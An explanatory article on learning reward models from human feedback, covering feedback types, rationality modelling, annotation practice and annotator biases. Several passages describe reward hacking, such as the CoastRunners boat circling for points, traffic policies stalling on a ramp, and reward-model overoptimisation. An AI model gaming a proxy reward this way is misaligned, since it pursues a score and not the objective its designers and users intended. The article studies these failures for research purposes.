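# Learning a reward model when the task reward is missing or hard to specify

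## Why rewards are learned and what a learned reward stands for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring more reward over time. Researchers usually write the rule that produces this number, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write it, or the rule they write rewards the wrong behaviour. A common solution is to collect evidence of what people want, such as their judgements about which of two attempts is better, and use it to fit a function, called a reward model, that scores any new attempt. The agent then trains on these scores.

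### States, actions and returns

Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard description. A state is the situation the agent is in; for a walking robot it might be the position and speed of every joint. An action is something the agent can do there, such as driving a motor. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, nowadays usually a neural network. A sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and the sum of the rewards along it is the return. Later rewards usually count for less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return:

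J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and E is the average over the trajectories the policy produces. The environment determines the states, the actions and how one state follows another, but the designer has to supply R.

A language model usually fits this scheme with a single step. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and one score arrives at the end. The trajectory is just the prompt and its answer, with no later step to discount.

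Putting everything into one number rests on an assumption that Richard Sutton named the reward hypothesis: any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives a short argument for a similar claim. If at least one possible history of the agent's behaviour is acceptable, then some reward function has only acceptable behaviour as its optimum, such as one that rewards acceptable histories and no others. This requires a reward that can depend on the whole history. A reward computed only from a robot's current position and action cannot express the goal of visiting each room exactly once, because a tenth visit looks the same as the first. The argument also doesn't help a designer write the function, because it assumes the acceptable histories are already known.

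### Two rewards that paid for the wrong thing

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the aim as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained on the score, assuming it would reflect progress in the race. The agent learned to steer into an isolated lagoon and turn in a large circle, knocking over three targets and timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

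The true objective is what the researchers wanted, in this case a finished race, and the training process never measured it. The score was a proxy reward, meaning any reward, written or learned, that training optimises in place of the true objective. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward but fails to achieve the true objective.

DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's circling to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps toward a goal so that it learns faster. Shaping can be safe if the designer assigns every state a "potential" and rewards each move with the new state's potential minus the old state's. A boat that returns to its starting point then receives a net bonus of zero (ignoring discounting), so it gains nothing by circling. Points for targets don't cancel this way, so every lap adds to the total.

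The CoastRunners score looks odd to anyone who has read the rules, but most people would accept the proxy that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used for a traffic simulation in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. Cars from an on-ramp merge onto a highway. A learned policy controls the acceleration of a few cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The true objective is a short average commute, and the proxy is high average speed. Small policy networks learned to merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. This raises the average speed because the highway cars, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, no longer have to brake. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which uses a similar simulation, adds that the stopped car also blocks those behind it, so their commute times grow without limit.

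Pan and colleagues tried nine faulty proxies across four simulated tasks. Five lowered the true reward and four did not, so hand-written rewards don't always fail. Checking beforehand whether the proxy and true reward rise and fall together would mostly have failed to identify the bad ones, because the two were positively correlated in nearly every case, including cases where the agent went on to hack the proxy. The ramp, the most quoted example, was the one exception with a negative correlation, so it was the one this check was most likely to catch.

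### From demonstrations to InstructGPT, 1998 to 2022

Researchers were looking for alternatives to hand-written rewards well before these examples. The systems built up to 2022 are small by present standards, but that work gave reward learning the form it still has.

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, introduced inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain an expert's observed behaviour. According to Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, he wanted to learn a reward rather than copy the expert's policy because a slight change in the environment can make the copied policy useless, whereas the reward still applies. Andrew Ng and Russell developed algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and ran into the problem that many rewards explain the same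 behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from this problem.

Demonstration also needs someone who can do the task. TAMER, the framework introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), needs only someone who can judge it. A trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. A model learns to predict these signals, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It does not sum future approval into a return, because the trainer is assumed to have already considered long-term effects. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game, at a stage when most self-taught programs had learned nothing.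 The best of those programs learned more slowly but eventually did far better, reaching hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the modern method to 2011, when two groups independently proposed learning from comparisons: judgements that one of two trajectories or actions is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought the idea to deep neural networks. Their system ran three processes side by side:

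1. The policy acted in a simulator and trained on the reward model's scores.
2. The system picked pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, one to two seconds long, and a person chose the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them.
3. The reward model trained to predict the choices, using the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred.

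On eight simulated robot tasks, agents that could not see the real reward learned from 700 comparisons and performed nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. Results on seven Atari games were less consistent, even with 5,500 comparisons.

The experiment people remember is the backflip, for which nobody had a reward function. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to flip, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, whereas contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm made them for most of the benchmark tasks. With no true reward to measure against, the evidence of success is a video, which is convincing because a viewer can see everything that matters in a backflip.

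In 2018 Leike and colleagues turned this design into a general research programme. They separated learning *what* to achieve from learning *how* to achieve it, and proposed that agents trained this way could later help people evaluate tasks too complex to evaluate alone. They stressed that success was not guaranteed.

In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to text. They trained a reward model on people's comparisons of summaries and optimised a language model against it. InstructGPT did the same in 2022 for the general range of instructions that users type. Yu and colleagues credit InstructGPT with showing that reinforcement learning is "irreplaceable" in aligning language models with what people intend. That seems too strong, because Kaufmann and colleagues report a revival of methods that tune a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward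 model.

### When a learned reward is worth its cost

Building a reward model takes people's time and introduces errors, so whether to build one depends on what the designer can already measure.

Sometimes a program can check success, as when a board game has a winner, an arithmetic problem has a right answer, or code passes its tests. A reward model would only approximate what the program computes exactly, so there is usually no reason to use one. (The boat's score was also computed exactly, but it did not test whether the boat had finished.) Even with an exact test, success may be too rare to learn from. An agent that earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise gets only zeros until it reaches the goal by chance. Designers often respond by rewarding closeness to the goal, which is again a hand-written proxy. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that shaped rewards tend to reward behaviour that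 usually accompanies success but has no value in itself.

A learned reward can help when success is rare, and the 2017 experiments give some evidence for this. Robot agents trained on a reward learned from 1,400 comparisons, which were generated automatically from the true reward, did slightly better than agents trained directly on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that typically leads up to high reward. The other good reason to learn a reward is that an existing check may cover only part of what people want. For example, code can pass every test and still be unreadable.

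In a second situation no program can check success, but a designer can write a rough reward. The usual one for a simulated walking robot adds up survival and forward movement and subtracts a penalty for effort. Arora and Doshi note that rough rewards are sufficient in many domains. The designer has some freedom in choosing the numbers, since multiplying a reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves the best policy unchanged. Arora and Doshi also give a harder example, a car letting another merge. The reward might be +1 whenever the difference in speed shrinks and −1 whenever it grows, but that leaves out the gaps in front and behind, and each addition has to be weighed against the rest. A designer who keeps adjusting weights after watching the agent drive is already giving feedback, but slowly and without recording it. It is probably less work to collect those judgements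 systematically and fit a reward to them.

For the remaining tasks, only people can judge how well an attempt went. Christiano and colleagues give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples, and most writing belongs here too. Having a person score every attempt is impractical for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a reward model, people judged less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions in the 2017 experiments, and an Atari run cost about 25 dollars in computing and 36 dollars in labelling at the US minimum wage. Those prices are for clips that a layperson can judge in a few seconds, and an expert's opinion of a long medical answer costs much more.

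The case for learning a reward also depends on an assumption, stated by Leike and colleagues, that judging how well a task was done is easier than doing it. They concede that this fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, where the judge has to answer the question to know whether "yes" is right. They suggest asking for an explanation as well, because checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one. That is plausible for a mathematical proof but less obvious for a forecast or a diagnosis, where a fluent explanation can support a wrong answer.

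### Where errors enter between the true objective and the policy

Every version of the method has the same four links:

true objective → feedback → reward model → policy

An error can enter at each of them, and the experiments above supply most of the examples.

An error in the true objective means that the agent serves the wrong aim or the wrong people. Pan and colleagues simulated insulin treatment with a reward for minimising a patient's health risk. Larger policies lowered the risk further by giving more insulin, and treatment became more expensive overall, even after counting the emergency visits it avoided. That policy is worse for a patient who has to choose the cheapest plan, and no amount of feedback from well-insured patients would reveal the problem. Leike and colleagues explicitly leave aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow.

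Feedback can misrepresent the objective, which is called judgement error. On most of the Atari games, training on human comparisons worked about as well as training on the same number of automatic ones, or slightly worse. It often worked no better than training on 40 per cent fewer automatic comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the causes were mistakes, disagreement between contractors and uneven labelling rates. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

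A reward model can fit the feedback and still make generalisation errors on behaviour the feedback didn't cover. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The early comparisons came from a policy that played differently from the later one, so the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. Like the boat's score, a learned reward is a proxy. It predicts what certain people would prefer, and the prediction is good for behaviour resembling what they saw.

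Policy optimisation can fail in two ways. The policy may never find the behaviour that the reward model scores highly. In the driving game Enduro, for example, agents rarely overtook another car through random exploration, so they had little to learn from. The policy may also find behaviour that the reward model overrates. With enough optimisation, the reward model's score then keeps rising while the true objective stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation.

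Because the reward model is separate from the policy, a designer can often tell where a failure comes from. If the policy gets low scores from the reward model, the problem is in the optimisation. If it gets high scores but people dislike what it does, the problem is in the reward model, the feedback or the choice of objective, and training the policy further will not help. New comparisons of the disputed behaviour narrow down the cause. If raters reject behaviour that the reward model scores highly, the reward model has generalised badly. If they approve of it but the people affected still object, the fault is in the feedback or the choice of objective.

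## Which kind of feedback to ask for

The designer of a reward model must first decide what feedback to ask people for. People might compare two attempts, score one, do the task themselves or push a robot's arm away from a table. To fit a reward model to such different acts, the designer needs to express them in the same form. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) does this by treating every kind of feedback as a choice among options, including options that nobody listed. For example, a person who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so switching it off is evidence about the reward.

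### Feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues call this reward-rational choice. For each kind of feedback the designer specifies a set C of options that the person could have picked, and a mapping ψ from each option to a trajectory. The mapping is necessary because a reward model can score a trajectory but not the press of a button. The chance that the person picks option c is then

P(c) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

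where r is the reward of a whole trajectory and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β is the rationality coefficient, which expresses how reliably the person's choices follow their reward. At β = 0 they pick at random, and as β grows they pick the best option almost every time. With two trajectories as the options and β set to 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

Pressing the off switch stands for the robot's trajectory up to that moment, followed by standing still. Not pressing it stands for the robot's whole planned trajectory. A press is therefore a comparison between two trajectories. A spoken instruction stands for many trajectories, and the formula uses their average reward. For example, "Do not go into the water" is consistent with a robot that never moves. Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who wanted a motionless robot would have said so. The formula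 accounts for this by comparing the instruction with the others the person could have given.

The table below covers six kinds of feedback. Its options and mappings follow Jeon and colleagues and, for ratings and feature descriptions, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025).

| Feedback | Options | What an option stands for | Cost to the person | What it reveals |
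|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | That trajectory | Watching both, with no need to be able to do the task | Which of the two is better, though one answer gives no idea by how much |
| Rating | The numbers on a scale, such as 1 to 10 | The trajectory under review, whatever the number | Watching one trajectory and keeping the scale steady between ratings | Roughly how good that trajectory is |
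| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | That trajectory | Doing the task with the controls available | That this trajectory is at least about as good as any other from the same start |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new position | Standing by throughout and intervening by hand | That the bent path is better than those that other pushes would have produced |
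| Switching off | Switch off, or do nothing | What the robot had done so far and then standing still, or its full plan | Watching throughout and losing the rest of the run | That stopping was better than carrying on, but not what would have been better still |
| Feature description | A set of features with a value, such as "fast on wet ground: bad" | Every moment that has those features | Knowing which features matter and putting a value on them | The worth of a whole class of situations |

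Ratings fit the scheme badly. If all ten possible ratings stand for the same trajectory, they all have the same reward, so the formula makes them equally likely whatever that reward is, and a rating gives no information about it. Metz and colleagues therefore train the reward model to predict the rating directly, and they do the same for feature descriptions. For simple approval and disapproval, Jeon and colleagues let approval stand for what the robot did and disapproval for what the person had expected it to do. They base this on experiments in which people rewarded and punished relative to their expectations. Under this interpretation, a person can approve of a clumsy jump early in training and disapprove of the same jump a week later.

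To combine several kinds of feedback, the designer multiplies their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot arm that must move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. They began with 1,371 candidate rewards and used three pieces of feedback: a reward that a designer had written for two environments, one improved path, and one comparison. The only candidates left were ones that produced the right path in all four environments they considered. They add that a person's choice of *which* feedback to give is also evidence, since someone who hits the off switch has decided that a gentle push would not be enough.

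### What happens when β is wrong

Suppose a person chooses among three trajectories worth 2, 1 and 0. At β = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At β = 5 the probabilities are about 0.99, 0.01 and 0. The average reward of the person's picks is 1.58 at β = 1 and 1.99 at β = 5, out of a possible 2. Jeon and colleagues show that β corresponds exactly to the gap between this average and the maximum, and that the formula requires no other assumption about the person.

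Now suppose a program learning from this person starts with two equally likely hypotheses. One is the truth, that the trajectories are worth 2, 1 and 0. The other is that the person is indifferent among them. The person then picks the worst trajectory by mistake. If the program assumes β = 1, its probability for the true hypothesis falls from 50 per cent to 21 per cent, and two later picks of the best trajectory bring it back above 50 per cent. If the program assumes β = 5, the probability falls to about 1 in 7,400, because such a reliable person would almost never make that mistake. It would then take nine picks of the best trajectory to bring the probability back above 50 per cent.

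If the person's real β is 1, that recovery never happens. Ten typical choices would be seven of the best trajectory, two of the middle one and one of the worst. For a program that assumes β = 5, these choices are evidence of almost 9,000 to 1 that the person is indifferent, and further choices make it more certain of this. With the correct β, the same ten choices favour the truth by 18 to 1. With β = 0.2, which is too low by the same factor, they still favour the truth, but only by about 3 to 1.

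A program that could also shrink the reward gaps would avoid this mistake, because the formula depends only on the product of β and the reward. Rewards of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 at β = 5 predict the same choices as rewards of 2, 1 and 0 at β = 1. Rescaling the rewards doesn't work when two kinds of feedback with different reliability train the same reward model, because no single rescaling suits both.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied how much this matters. Earlier work had mostly set β to 1 or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues simulated people who gave demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops in small grid worlds. The reward depended on the colour of each cell, and there were 1,000 candidate rewards. To estimate β, they first gave the simulated person four known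 rewards and collected five responses for each. They then inferred an unknown reward from five more responses. They measured regret, the true reward an agent loses by optimising the inferred reward instead of the true one.

When the simulated person was very unreliable, the fitted β gave much lower regret than the default of 1 and did about as well as the true β. Overestimating β did far more damage than underestimating it, as in the example above. Ghosal and colleagues partly explain this by proving that, after any choice other than the best one, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

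They also claim that assuming a low β does no harm when the person never errs, because the true reward is then among the best-fitting ones at any β. The proof leaves out the denominator of the formula, and the claim is false in general, because a reward with a wider gap between the chosen option and the rest can fit a perfect choice better than the true reward does. Their simulations do support the more modest advice to guess low when unsure of β, although this slows learning, and at β = 0 the person's answers provide no information about the reward.

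People also make systematic errors. Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrators who cared too little about the future, who focused on the most intense moment of an experience, or who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β reduced regret for the first two groups but not for the optimists. Even where it helped, a program that knew the exact bias often did much better. β models random error, so it cannot describe an optimist who keeps misjudging the same risk in the same direction.

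### Demonstrations or comparisons

A demonstration seems more informative than a comparison, because it singles out one trajectory from all possible ones, while a comparison only picks between two. Jeon and colleagues tested this with error-free simulated feedback on eight grids, four for learning and four for testing. Demonstrations narrowed the candidate rewards quickly and then stopped helping, while comparisons took longer but gave a more exact result. A program that could ask for either at each step did best by starting with demonstrations and finishing with comparisons. Borja Ibarz and colleagues had already chosen this order by hand for Atari games in 2018.

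Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, explain why the advantage shifts between demonstrations and comparisons. Each piece of error-free feedback rules out some of the candidate rewards. A single demonstration rules out many at once, because it shows that the demonstrated action was at least as good as every alternative at each state it visits. But comparisons can rank two mediocre trajectories against each other, which a demonstration never does.

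With five queries in one small grid, demonstrations left the fewest candidate rewards, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. Comparisons came close to demonstrations at 15 to 20 queries. Corrections and stops levelled off much earlier because new ones tended to rule out rewards that were already excluded. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the fewest candidates, because the proof allows comparisons between any two trajectories and every other kind of feedback amounts to a special case.

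All of these results assume that people make no mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues dropped that assumption and calculated the information gain of each kind of feedback, meaning how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward. They gave the simulated person the same β for every kind. Demonstrations were the most informative kind at high β but less informative than comparisons at low β, so asking for demonstrations first is good advice only when the demonstrators are reliable. An unreliable demonstrator picks almost at random from a huge set of trajectories, most of which provide little information about the reward. In a comparison, the same person can only choose between two trajectories, and the program can select a pair for which the answer matters.

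The wrong β can also make a program choose the wrong question. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. A program that assumed 1 for all three overrated demonstrations and underrated comparisons, and using the correct β to choose questions was especially important. When the assumed β was too high for every kind of feedback and demonstrations were the most reliable, using the correct β to interpret the answers had a larger effect than using it to choose the questions.

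Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The controls for demonstrating were slippery, so the agent didn't always go where the person steered it. Fitting β improved what the program learned from demonstrations but made little or no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was particularly large when the program could choose between the two kinds of feedback. The study confirms that a difference in reliability matters when it exists, but the researchers created that difference themselves, and with seven participants the study can't show how often ordinary tasks have one.

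### Six kinds of feedback on the same tasks

The grid worlds above are small enough that the programs in them can check every candidate reward. Metz and colleagues trained neural reward models on ten larger tasks: six simulated walking or swimming bodies, a robot arm sweeping an object into place, and three driving tasks. They compared six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, feature descriptions, and preferences between two feature descriptions. Programs generated all the feedback, about 10,000 items of each kind, from the true reward or expert policies.

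No kind of feedback was best on every task. On three tasks, some kinds produced agents as good as the experts, but on others, such as the swimmer and the four-legged "ant", every kind produced agents much worse than those trained on the true reward. Feature descriptions and preferences between those descriptions were generally best, although demonstrations were best for the swimmer. Comparisons, the usual choice, had no general advantage. When Metz and colleagues added errors to the feedback, feature descriptions were also the most robust, while ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward.

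Feature descriptions probably succeeded largely because of how the researchers generated them. A program grouped all the recorded moments into about 10,000 clusters and attached the average true reward to each. This nearly gives the reward model a table of the true reward, which no person could fill in. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting these descriptions from people is difficult. The experiment also uses the same number of items for each kind of feedback, although 10,000 demonstrations would take a person vastly more effort than 10,000 ratings. It therefore shows what a reward model can learn from each kind of feedback, but not how much it can learn per hour of a person's time.

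Judging a reward model by its correlation with the true reward can be misleading, because a high correlation did not reliably lead to a good agent. On the humanoid task, agents came close to expert level with rewards that correlated poorly with the true one, while on the ant task agents did poorly despite a high correlation.

Averaging the reward models from all six kinds of feedback gave mixed results. For the simulated cheetah, the average matched the best single kind, but for the two-legged walker it matched the typical single kind or did worse. Giving less weight to uncertain models did not fix this. In a smaller trial on the cheetah, corrections were the weakest kind, and every pair that excluded them did better than either member alone. An average weights a bad source as heavily as a good one. Jeon and colleagues' method would give the bad source a low β instead, but Metz and colleagues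 did not fit β in their main experiments.

### Feedback from more than one environment

The environment in which people give feedback matters as well as the kind of feedback they give. If a robot learns in a room with no lava, none of its trajectories touch lava, so feedback from that room can't show how bad lava is. Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. They also generated 200 small random grids and worked out which rewards were consistent with every optimal demonstration in each. In some grids the demonstrations determined the reward almost completely, while in others a wide range of rewards remained possible.

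Their remedy is to choose the environments first and the feedback second. A program lists everything that any feedback in any training environment could rule out. It then repeatedly adds the environment that covers the most remaining items, until the whole list is covered. It selects demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or stops from those environments in the same way.

Larian and colleagues tested this method on 50 simple grids and 50 grids with lava, holding out 10 of each for testing. They compared it with drawing the same number of queries at random from all the training environments. The selected feedback gave zero regret on the unseen simple grids and close to zero on the unseen lava grids, while random selection left clear regret on both. The method used only slightly fewer environments than random selection (for example, 4.3 instead of 5.2 for demonstrations on the simple grids),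 so most of the benefit must come from which environments and queries it selects.

The program that makes these selections has access to the true reward, and its feedback contains no errors. A designer with that access would not need to learn the reward. The result is best read as an upper limit on what good selection can achieve, and as a reason to spread a fixed budget over environments that differ in ways people care about.

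### Rules for choosing

Unlike these studies, *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) accounts for the effort people spend giving feedback. It describes a program for robots that must learn to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. The program looks for situations where its earlier predictions were wrong. It then picks a kind of feedback based on how much it has learned from that kind so far, how much effort it takes to give and how likely the person is to respond. In four simulated tasks, this did as well as or better than always asking for the kind that took the least effort or the kind people were most likely to give. However, the program needs the effort levels and response rates in advance, and it assumes that every answer is accurate.

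The following rules draw on all of this work. The evidence comes from simulation, mostly of robots and games, apart from the seven people in the grid-world study. Metz and colleagues list language models as future work. In that setting, a demonstration is a written answer and a correction is an edited one.

- Ask for demonstrations first if people can do the task well and the budget is small, then switch to comparisons. If people struggle with the task or its controls, start with comparisons. The error-free grids of Jeon and colleagues support the first half of this rule and the calculations of Ghosal and colleagues the second.
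- Estimate β separately for each kind of feedback before combining them. Twenty responses to known rewards were enough in the simulations of Ghosal and colleagues, though real people may find it hard to act on a reward they have only been told about. Where no estimate is possible, choose a low value.
- Use corrections where mistakes are costly and someone is watching anyway. In the experiments of Anand and Saisubramanian they reduced side effects with less feedback than the other kinds, but they required constant supervision. Simple approval needed many more responses.
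- Check that the answer can express the distinction that matters. In the vase task, breaking a vase on carpet was a mild side effect and breaking one on a hard floor a severe one. A plain "no" treated both as severe, so the robot could learn the difference only if people also reported how bad the damage was.
- Pick examples that differ in what people care about. When Larian and colleagues drew queries at random on the lava grids, emergency stops taught more than comparisons, because people stop a robot just before it enters lava, whereas two random trajectories rarely differ in whether they touch it.
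- Add a second kind of feedback only after testing that it helps. The walker gained nothing from all six. Order can matter too: Anand and Saisubramanian found that demonstrations worked better before corrections when a robot had to push a box, and better after them in the vase task.

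## Collecting judgements that people can give reliably

A designer who has chosen comparisons still has to decide which attempts people should compare, what counts as better, who is qualified to judge, and which judgements to discard. Companies rarely publish how they do this. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book about training language models on human feedback, Lambert calls collection one of the most opaque parts of the process. He writes that the largest recent public collections are the HelpSteer datasets from the chip maker NVIDIA, which are therefore the source of much of what outsiders know.

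### From sampled answers to a label

The designer first samples the behaviour that people will judge. Lambert advises sampling from the model in training or a close relative, because each family of models writes in its own way and the reward model has to score that way of writing. The Pong agents that rallied forever went wrong for a similar reason, since the comparisons they learned from covered only early behaviour. Lambert concedes that the need to sample this way is not well documented. The makers of a public dataset can't follow his advice, because they don't know whose model it will train. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took answers for one such dataset from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, and paired answers from two different models for each prompt.

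Wang and colleagues instructed annotators to rate each pair of responses on a six-step scale, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", or to reject both. Annotators had to explain their choice in one or two sentences. Those judging code also had to consider whether it had enough comments to be readable. Annotators could search the web but not use language models.

Designers usually reduce the six steps to a plain choice before training, as Lambert notes, so the steps are less useful than they look. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, finds that scores and written comments in HelpSteer3 add only a little to plain choices when the aim is to recover the annotators' overall preference, though that aim favours plain choices from the start. The comments did help to explain why annotators disagreed. How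 strongly annotators state a preference also seems to depend on who manages them. One vendor's annotators tended to answer "better", while another's clustered around the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suspect that the difference came from the vendors' training or from easier prompts in the second group.

More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. They needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, work experience as a software engineer to judge code, and fluency to judge other languages. Such expertise is expensive. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected about 3,000 judgements on 30 legal tasks from practising lawyers and valued the lawyers' time at 48,500 dollars, or roughly 16 dollars a judgement.

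Three to five people judged each HelpSteer3 pair. Wang and colleagues dropped a pair if anyone had rejected both answers. For each remaining pair, they took the three judgements closest to one another, dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points, and otherwise rounded their average. Pairs that averaged to a tie stayed in the dataset but were not used to train the reward model.

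The cycle then repeats with answers from the updated model. Lambert describes a small contract of about $500,000 in which a vendor delivers weekly batches for six weeks. The team uses the first batches to correct the instructions and discards more of them than of later batches. It hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If its training system isn't ready by then, the team pays for comparisons of answers from a model it doesn't trust.

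### Agreement and the ceiling on accuracy

If two careful people often disagree about which answer is better, no reward model can match both of them. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa (κ), which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4 per cent of the time. With chance agreement at 50 per cent, κ is about 0.43 overall, 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts. Other datasets show somewhat more agreement. In *TaP* (2025), annotators agreed on nearly 80 per cent of 300 samples. *UrbanAlign* (2026) uses public votes on pairs of images of places and splits the voters into two random halves. The majorities of the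 two halves agreed on 78 to 87 per cent of pairs, depending on the question, such as which place looked livelier, safer or more depressing.

HelpSteer3 reports a weighted κ of 0.89, in which a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement. This figure was calculated after filtering the judgements to keep the three most similar. If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always match, so this filter would produce perfect agreement from random choices. A six-step scale weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), κ for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after extra quality controls, which included the same filter. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports only 0.389 for preferences derived from the HelpSteer2 ratings. The 0.706 and 0.389 figures measure slightly different things, but the lower one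 is probably closer to how much people really agree.

The paper on research reports treats its 71.4 per cent agreement rate between experts as a practical upper bound for any model trained on those labels. Its own model reached 65.7 per cent, and it attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs. That bound is correct only if the experts agree completely on some pairs and choose at random on the rest. If every pair is equally hard instead, each expert must side with the more common view 83 per cent of the time to produce the same agreement (0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 0.71). A perfect model would then score 83 per cent against one expert's labels and about 92 per cent against the majority of three. The true upper bound is therefore at least 71.4 per cent, and the model may have had much more room to improve than the paper suggests.

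*TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which five designers judged each pair of graphic designs, gives two ceilings for model accuracy. The first is 74.1 per cent, which is how often the average designer sided with the panel's majority. A model can legitimately beat this figure, because it can learn what the panel tends to prefer without sharing any one designer's quirks. The second is 76.7 per cent, the score of a model that got every clear pair right and guessed on the split ones, which implies that the panel split on almost half the pairs. *TASTE* recommends reporting accuracy separately for unanimous, majority and split pairs, which shows whether a model fails on pairs where all the designers agreed.

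Yang and colleagues point out that people may agree because they are all reacting to the same surface cue, so high agreement doesn't prove that they are judging the right thing. To test whether lawyers' judgements tracked quality, they had a language model write answers at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers' comparisons matched the intended order 66.9 per cent of the time, while their scores against written criteria matched it 54.2 per cent of the time. The comparisons also took less than half as long.

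### Biases that annotators share

Random mistakes cancel out over many annotators, but shared ones don't, such as favouring an answer for its length or formatting. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) measured both preferences in MultiPref, a public dataset of about 31,000 judgements by 227 annotators. Answers at least one and a half times as long as their rivals won about 73 per cent of the time, as did answers with Markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and bold type) against answers without it. Not all of these wins reflect bias, since some of the longer answers were surely better. The effect of length also seems to vary between datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that length had only a weak effect on its own in HH-RLHF, an early dataset from the AI company Anthropic.

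Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found a similar preference for lists in data used to train several popular reward models. When only one of two answers had a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4 per cent of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these as human choices, but Wang and colleagues note that language models labelled part of the data.

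Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers so that mainly one feature changed, such as length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, to separate its effect from that of the quality that often comes with it. People judged 100 pairs of answers for each feature. On average, these features made people slightly less likely to choose an answer (a correlation of −0.12) but made a reward model more likely to score it higher (+0.36). Reward models can therefore learn from a weak pattern in the labels to strongly favour features that people don't.

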